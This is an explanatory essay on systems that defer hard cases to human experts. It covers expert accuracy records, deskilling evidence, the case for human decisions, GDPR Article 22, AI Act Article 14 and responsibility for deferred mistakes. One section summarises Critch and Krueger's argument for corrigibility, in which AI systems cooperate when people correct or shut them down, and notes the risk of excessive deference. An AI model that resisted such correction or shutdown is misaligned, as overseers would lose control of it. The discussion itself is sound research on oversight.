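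Such records seem more reliable for comparing workers than for comparing accuracy across dialects. If all the workers had been equally accurate, chance would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. The actual figure was 13, so some workers really were much more accurate than others. The differences between dialects were about the size that chance would produce, so a manager who confronted one worker about a seven-point gap between dialects would probably be reacting to chance.

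Comparing analysts by raw accuracy is misleading if one gets more ambiguous cases than another, so comparisons should ideally use a shared sample. Errors in the recorded labels also distort comparisons, because an analyst who answers correctly is marked wrong when the label is wrong. Employers could limit the harm to analysts by using accuracy estimates only to assign cases, and letting analysts see and challenge their own records.

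Accurate experts also bear a burden, because the system sends them more work. One comparison method sent every tweet to the same five of the 20 simulated experts. The researchers reduced this concentration in their own system by randomly ignoring each expert's answer on 20% of training cases, which spread the work more evenly but did not limit how much any expert received.

### Do experts lose skill?

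If a model handles most cases, experts may lose the ability to handle them without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study that measured such a loss directly. That study, by Budzyń and colleagues, looked at colonoscopy, where doctors search for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous.

That 2025 study covered 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect growths. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

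A fall of that size would matter to patients, but the study doesn't prove that AI caused it. The study didn't randomly assign doctors or patients, and it had no comparison group that never used AI. The patients examined without AI in the second period may have differed from those in the first, and seasonal changes or other trends could also have contributed. Three months is too short to show whether any loss persists or grows.

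More importantly for deferral, the AI assisted the doctors by pointing out possible growths during procedures they still carried out themselves. They may have come to rely on its prompts and searched less carefully without them. In a deferral system that gives no advice, the expert judges every deferred case unaided, which keeps that skill in use.

Deferral could also erode skill by taking away the ordinary cases that experts need to stay in practice and trainees need to learn. The risk depends on how many cases each person still gets. If a model takes 95% of the purchases and a fraud team keeps all its analysts, each analyst reviews a twentieth as many purchases as before. If the team shrinks in proportion, the remaining analysts review as many as before, but a narrower range.

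An experiment could separate these effects by randomly assigning experts to one of three kinds of work for several months: ordinary cases without AI, ordinary cases with AI advice, or deferred cases only. All the experts would then judge the same mixed set of cases without AI. Until such evidence exists, the random sample of ordinary cases used to fill gaps in experts' records can also help keep them in practice, though it takes some of their time.

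## When should a human decide, and who answers for the result?

Under the basic deferral rule, people receive fewer cases as models improve. Suppose analysts are right on 90% of purchases of every kind, and their reviews cost nothing. If the classifier is less accurate than they are on 30% of purchases, the system defers those 30%. If the next model is less accurate on only 5%, the system defers only 5%, and a later model may leave the analysts with none. A series of software updates can thus end human review without anyone having decided to end it.

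Few people would mind this for card payments, but many would object to it for prison sentences or child custody. Some would object even if the model made fewer mistakes than a judge.

### The case for accuracy first

The main argument for giving a decision to whoever is more accurate, human or algorithm, is that mistakes hurt people. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) compared New York judges' bail decisions with simulated decisions based on an algorithm's risk predictions. They estimated that the algorithm could jail up to 41.9% fewer defendants without raising the crime rate, which included missed court dates. If so, a rule that reserves bail decisions for human judges keeps many people in jail who could safely be at home. The estimate is uncertain because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, but even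 a much smaller reduction would matter to the people it kept out of jail.

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) considers several grounds for such a right, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons. Huq finds that none of them justifies a general right, and proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. Someone who suspected a careless or biased model could challenge it in court, but couldn't insist that a person replace it.

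### The case for a human decision

The opposing view is that people have a claim to more than a correct result. A French law of 1978 already forbade courts to base a judgment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile of them. Tasioulas (2023), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, argues that debates about AI judges focus on whether their rulings would be legally correct and neglect the process. A defendant also has an interest in an explanation, in a judge who can answer for the decision, and in reciprocity, a relationship in which one person judges another as an equal. Even a model that always chose the right sentence could not take part in that relationship. Tasioulas concludes that replacing judges with AI may have drawbacks that accuracy figures don't measure, but not that AI could never properly replace a judge.

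A related argument is that people should be able to contest a decision. An applicant who thinks a refusal was based on a mistake needs someone who can listen, consider a fact the form had no box for, and change the result.

Reciprocity requires a person to make the decision, but an explanation and a hearing can come after a model has decided. A human decision-maker can fail to provide either, as when an official spends two minutes on a file and gives no reasons.

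Public support for human judges seems to depend partly on beliefs about accuracy. In two experiments, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022, *Having Your Day in Robot Court*) found that people rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer than proceedings before an AI judge. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave decisions that were easier to interpret. The belief that human judges are more accurate and thorough seemed to explain the gap better than doubts about whether an AI judge could understand someone's perspective. Support for human judges might therefore weaken if people came to believe that AI judges made fewer mistakes. That would not refute Tasioulas, because his argument is about what people are owed rather than what they currently prefer.

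### Human authority as a safeguard

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, defend human authority for a different reason. They use "deference" to mean that an AI system leaves certain decisions to people, possibly even when the system has better information about which choice is right. They compare this to a doctor who is sure that a patient needs an anaesthetic to sleep, but who must by law ask for consent and expects the patient to refuse. The doctor accepts the refusal because the patient has the authority to decide, regardless of who knows more. Learning to defer instead gives the expert a case only when the expert is likely to do better.

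This deference is meant to keep systems *corrigible*, meaning that they cooperate when people try to correct them or shut them down. Critch and Krueger argue that a system should actively seek human correction, particularly on decisions that could make later correction harder. An accuracy comparison can't replace this safeguard, because it relies on the labels and objective that people may need to correct. If the labels are faulty, a model trained on them can score higher than the experts who see the fault.

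Critch and Krueger also warn against too much deference. If a powerful system that ran a city's electricity grid let a single person shut it down, many people could suffer or die. They cite work showing that systems perform worse when they must obey every command, and call for experiments to find the right balance between deference and autonomy.

### Where the positions really part

A small change to the deferral rule makes the disagreement clearer. Let $b(x)$ be the value of having a person decide case $x$, on the same scale as accuracy. The system then defers when

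$$P(m=y\mid x)+b(x)-c\;>\;\max_k P(y=k\mid x).$$

If $b(x)=0.05$ and there is no deferral cost, a human decision is worth up to five extra mistakes per hundred cases. Someone who cares only about accuracy sets $b(x)$ to zero. Someone who values dignity but will trade some of it for accuracy chooses a moderate value. A strict right to a human decision, for example in sentencing, makes $b(x)$ so large that no gain in accuracy can outweigh it. On the safety view, $b(x)$ is high when a decision would be hard to reverse or would weaken people's control over the system.

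A benefits agency might have 1,000 claims, of which a model would decide 970 correctly and human officers 900. The model would approve 700 claims and refuse 300, with 15 mistakes in each group. On accuracy alone, it should decide every claim. Having officers decide them all would add 70 mistakes, some of which would leave disabled people without money they are owed. That is hard to justify, especially if the officers are rushed and give no reasons.

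Letting claimants appeal to an officer would preserve the hearing and the explanation at a lower cost. Suppose all 15 wrongly refused claimants appeal, and officers decide 90% of appeals correctly. Officers would then fix 13.5 of the model's mistakes on average, but wrongly reverse 10% of the correct refusals they reviewed. Appeals would raise accuracy if fewer than 135 of the 285 correctly refused claimants appealed, and lower it if more did. Even then, the agency might still want appeals, because refusing an eligible person usually does more harm than paying an ineligible one. Claimants can also bring new facts to a hearing, which could make officers more accurate than they are on paper files.

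The safety argument is weak for a single claim, because the agency can reopen it next month. It is much stronger for decisions about the system itself, such as who may retrain the model, move the threshold or switch it off. Similarly, people should be able to replace a model that runs the electricity grid, even if it balances supply and demand better than any engineer. Requiring several authorised people to agree on a shutdown would reduce the risk of one person's error while keeping the decision in human hands.

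Much of the conflict therefore disappears if people can get reasons, appeal to a person and stop the system. The remaining disagreement is about whether a human decision has value of its own. Such value seems plausible for a prison sentence, where a community condemns one of its members, but much less plausible for a decision about a bus pass.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

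The leading case on what counts as an automated decision is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which concerns SCHUFA, a German agency that predicts whether people will repay their debts. According to the National Law Review, SCHUFA argued that its scores weren't decisions because any harm came from the independent choices of whoever used them. The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party, such as a bank, "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes two of the court's reasons: a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases, and treating the score as mere preparation would have left a gap in people's protection. So a human signature doesn't take a decision outside Article 22 if the person who signs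 nearly always follows the score.

Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed a new version in 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objects that the proposal would no longer frame the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft of the member states' position appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations on the final text come next (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the existing article still applies.

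Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight of high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of July 2026, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults;
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
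- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or reverse the output in any particular situation;
- stop the system safely.

These duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment, available on EUR-Lex, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit assessment and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It isn't clear whether retraining a rejector or moving its threshold would count as a significant change.

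Annex III exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The fraud team in the running example would therefore have no duties under Article 14 for that use, but a lender that used the same deferral method to assess credit would have them.

### Is it enough to defer some of the cases?

Article 22 applies to each decision separately. Suppose a lender's system receives 1,000 loan applications, approves 600, refuses 200 and defers 200 to loan officers. The 800 approvals and refusals are solely automated, however carefully the officers consider the other 200. The lender needs an exception for those 800 decisions, and the applicants need a way to reach a person even though the rejector did not defer their cases.

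Deferral can make the contract exception harder to use. If officers already decide 200 applications, the lender will struggle to argue that full automation is necessary for the rest. The Commission's proposal would remove this difficulty by allowing the exception even if a person could have made the decision.

The lender could instead send every refusal to an officer. This would increase the officers' work from 200 applications to 400 and reduce coverage from 80% to 60%. The lender would still need an exception for the automatic approvals, because Article 22 isn't limited to unfavourable decisions, though approved applicants have little reason to complain.

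Officers who decide a deferred case without seeing a score make the decision themselves. If they see a score and nearly always follow it, the SCHUFA ruling suggests that the decision may still count as automated. Deferring a case can also have serious effects, such as a longer wait in jail. The ruling didn't concern routing, but the law firm Noerr points out that the court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. A future court could therefore treat a deferral with such effects as a decision too.

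Article 14 is more flexible because it doesn't generally require a person to decide each case. But deferral alone isn't sufficient oversight, because the system determines which cases people see, and nobody reviews the ones it gets wrong with high confidence. Overseers also need to be able to examine the cases the system decides itself, reverse those decisions and stop the system. The random sample of ordinary cases recommended earlier for measuring accuracy would also help them find these errors.

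Article 14 largely rules out automatic decisions for one use, remote biometric identification. When a system identifies someone, for example by their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. A system that acted alone on its most confident matches would break this rule. Lawmakers may exempt police, migration, border control and asylum authorities where they consider the requirement disproportionate.

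What counts as effective oversight in practice remains vague. The timeline in the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one published technical standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) adds that the duty to make people aware of automation bias will be hard to enforce. The duty falls mainly on the companies that supply a system, but the bias also comes from the design of the work, much of which is controlled by the organisation that uses the system.

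### Who is responsible when a deferred case goes wrong?

A loan officer might receive a deferred application late in the day, with no reason shown for the deferral and a quota that allows two minutes to decide. If the officer refuses an applicant who would have repaid, the applicant loses the chance to buy a house.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, explains why it may be hard to hold anyone responsible for what a learning machine does. We normally blame a machine's maker or operator because they can know and control how it behaves. If a machine changes its own rules as it learns, nobody may be able to predict its behaviour, and so nobody has enough control to deserve the blame. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

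Managers can often predict how many mistakes a deferral system will make, even if they can't predict which ones. This can partly close the gap that seems to arise because nobody chose to send a particular application to a particular officer. In the earlier example of 1,000 purchases, the model kept 900 and got 855 right. A manager who chose that threshold after seeing the test results accepted about 45 mistakes and can answer for that choice. The manager still can't give each of those 45 customers a person's reason for the decision, so the gap in explanation remains.

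The opposite danger is that the wrong person is blamed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares a human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator protects the technology by taking the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They made serious mistakes, but the automation had also handed them control at the hardest moment.

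The loan officer has more control than Elish's term usually implies, because the officer actually makes the decision. But the officer doesn't choose the cases, the time limit or the information on the screen. Critch and Krueger suggest that a safe handoff should leave "a state from which a human controller can proceed safely". A handoff that gives the officer two minutes and no explanation probably doesn't meet that standard.

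Error records can make the unfairness worse. In the purchase example, the analyst's error rate was higher than the model's because the analyst got the harder cases, and only the analyst's errors have a person's name attached. Someone who looked only at the error rates would blame the analyst, even though the analyst had prevented 25 mistakes.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight. The policies can therefore legitimise flawed algorithms by letting agencies and vendors point to the human as a safeguard. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter similarly says that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

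The lender in the example could easily misuse deferral in this way, by telling a regulator that experienced officers decide all the difficult cases and leaving out the two-minute limit. Handling the cases that aren't deferred carefully also doesn't make the whole process fair. Canetti and colleagues suggest that a process with deferrals might count as "procedurally fair" if whoever takes over never makes mistakes, but loan officers do make mistakes.

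Still, Green's criticism applies more strongly to people who check a model's output than to people who decide cases themselves. A team can measure whether its experts do better than the model on deferred cases, and the analyst in the purchase example clearly did. But the team can't conclude from good results on deferred cases that the model's decisions on the cases it keeps are acceptable, or that the organisation should be using the model at all. Green's proposal addresses both problems. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public could review the plan.

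### How to share responsibility more fairly

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two conditions for human control. A system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and their own moral responsibility for it. If a lender cares about hardship but trains its rejector only on accuracy, the system would fail the first condition. The loan officer can't satisfy the second because nobody has explained how the system works, but the manager who set the threshold could. These criteria are philosophical, so an experiment can't show whether they are right, but a team could test whether its staff understand the system well enough to meet the second condition.

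Logs and explanations would give people some of that understanding. Ruggieri and Pugnana argue that systems that recognise their own limits support accountability, but this helps only if someone records why each deferral happened. They distinguish cases that are ambiguous from cases unlike the training data, such as a patient younger than anyone the model learned from. A deferral system could report this difference along with other reasons:

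| Reason for deferral | How it could help the expert |
|---|---|
| Two answers are almost equally likely | Look for evidence that separates them |
| The case is unlike the training data | Check the unusual feature and treat any model score with suspicion |
| The expert has a better record on such cases | Judge the case as usual |
| A rule reserves the decision for a person | Allow time for a hearing and written reasons |
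| The case is part of a random sample | Don't assume that it is difficult |

The log should also record the model version, the threshold, what the expert saw and how much time they had. An investigator could then tell whether a mistake came from poor judgment or poor conditions. An explanation that names the two likely answers reveals part of the model's prediction, which can bias the expert. Experiments have tested telling experts only that the model deferred, with mixed results, and a small pilot study tested guidance for clinicians. None of these studies compared different reasons for deferral, so we don't yet know how useful the advice in the table is.

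Experts should also be able to return a case, ask for more information or pass it to a colleague. Suppose an analyst reviews 100 deferred cases and gets 85 right, but feels lost on 20 of the 100 and gets only 10 of those right. Passing those 20 to a senior colleague who would get 15 right raises the total to 90, but requires 20 more reviews. This works only if analysts can tell when they are lost and managers don't count returned cases against them.

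Critch and Krueger describe Electric Elves, an early office assistant that could transfer control flexibly in this way. Researchers at the University of Southern California used it for six months to schedule meetings and order meals. It weighed the likely quality of each party's decision against the chance of getting a response and the harm from delay. Its use shows that flexible transfers are feasible for low-stakes work, but does not show that a right to return cases would protect experts from unfair blame.

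The remaining proposal is to make whoever sets the threshold legally liable. Existing law does this only in part. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable when defective products cause injury, property damage or loss of data. It doesn't cover an applicant whose only harm is being refused a loan, and a lender that only uses the software isn't normally its manufacturer. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

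There seems to be no direct evidence on how such liability would affect the thresholds managers set, but the incentives depend on which mistakes it covers. A manager who answers only for the model's mistakes can most easily reduce that liability by deferring more cases and letting the officers take the blame. If the manager answers for every mistake, whether the model or an officer decided the case, the manager has reason to defer only when the officers would do better and to give them enough time to do so.
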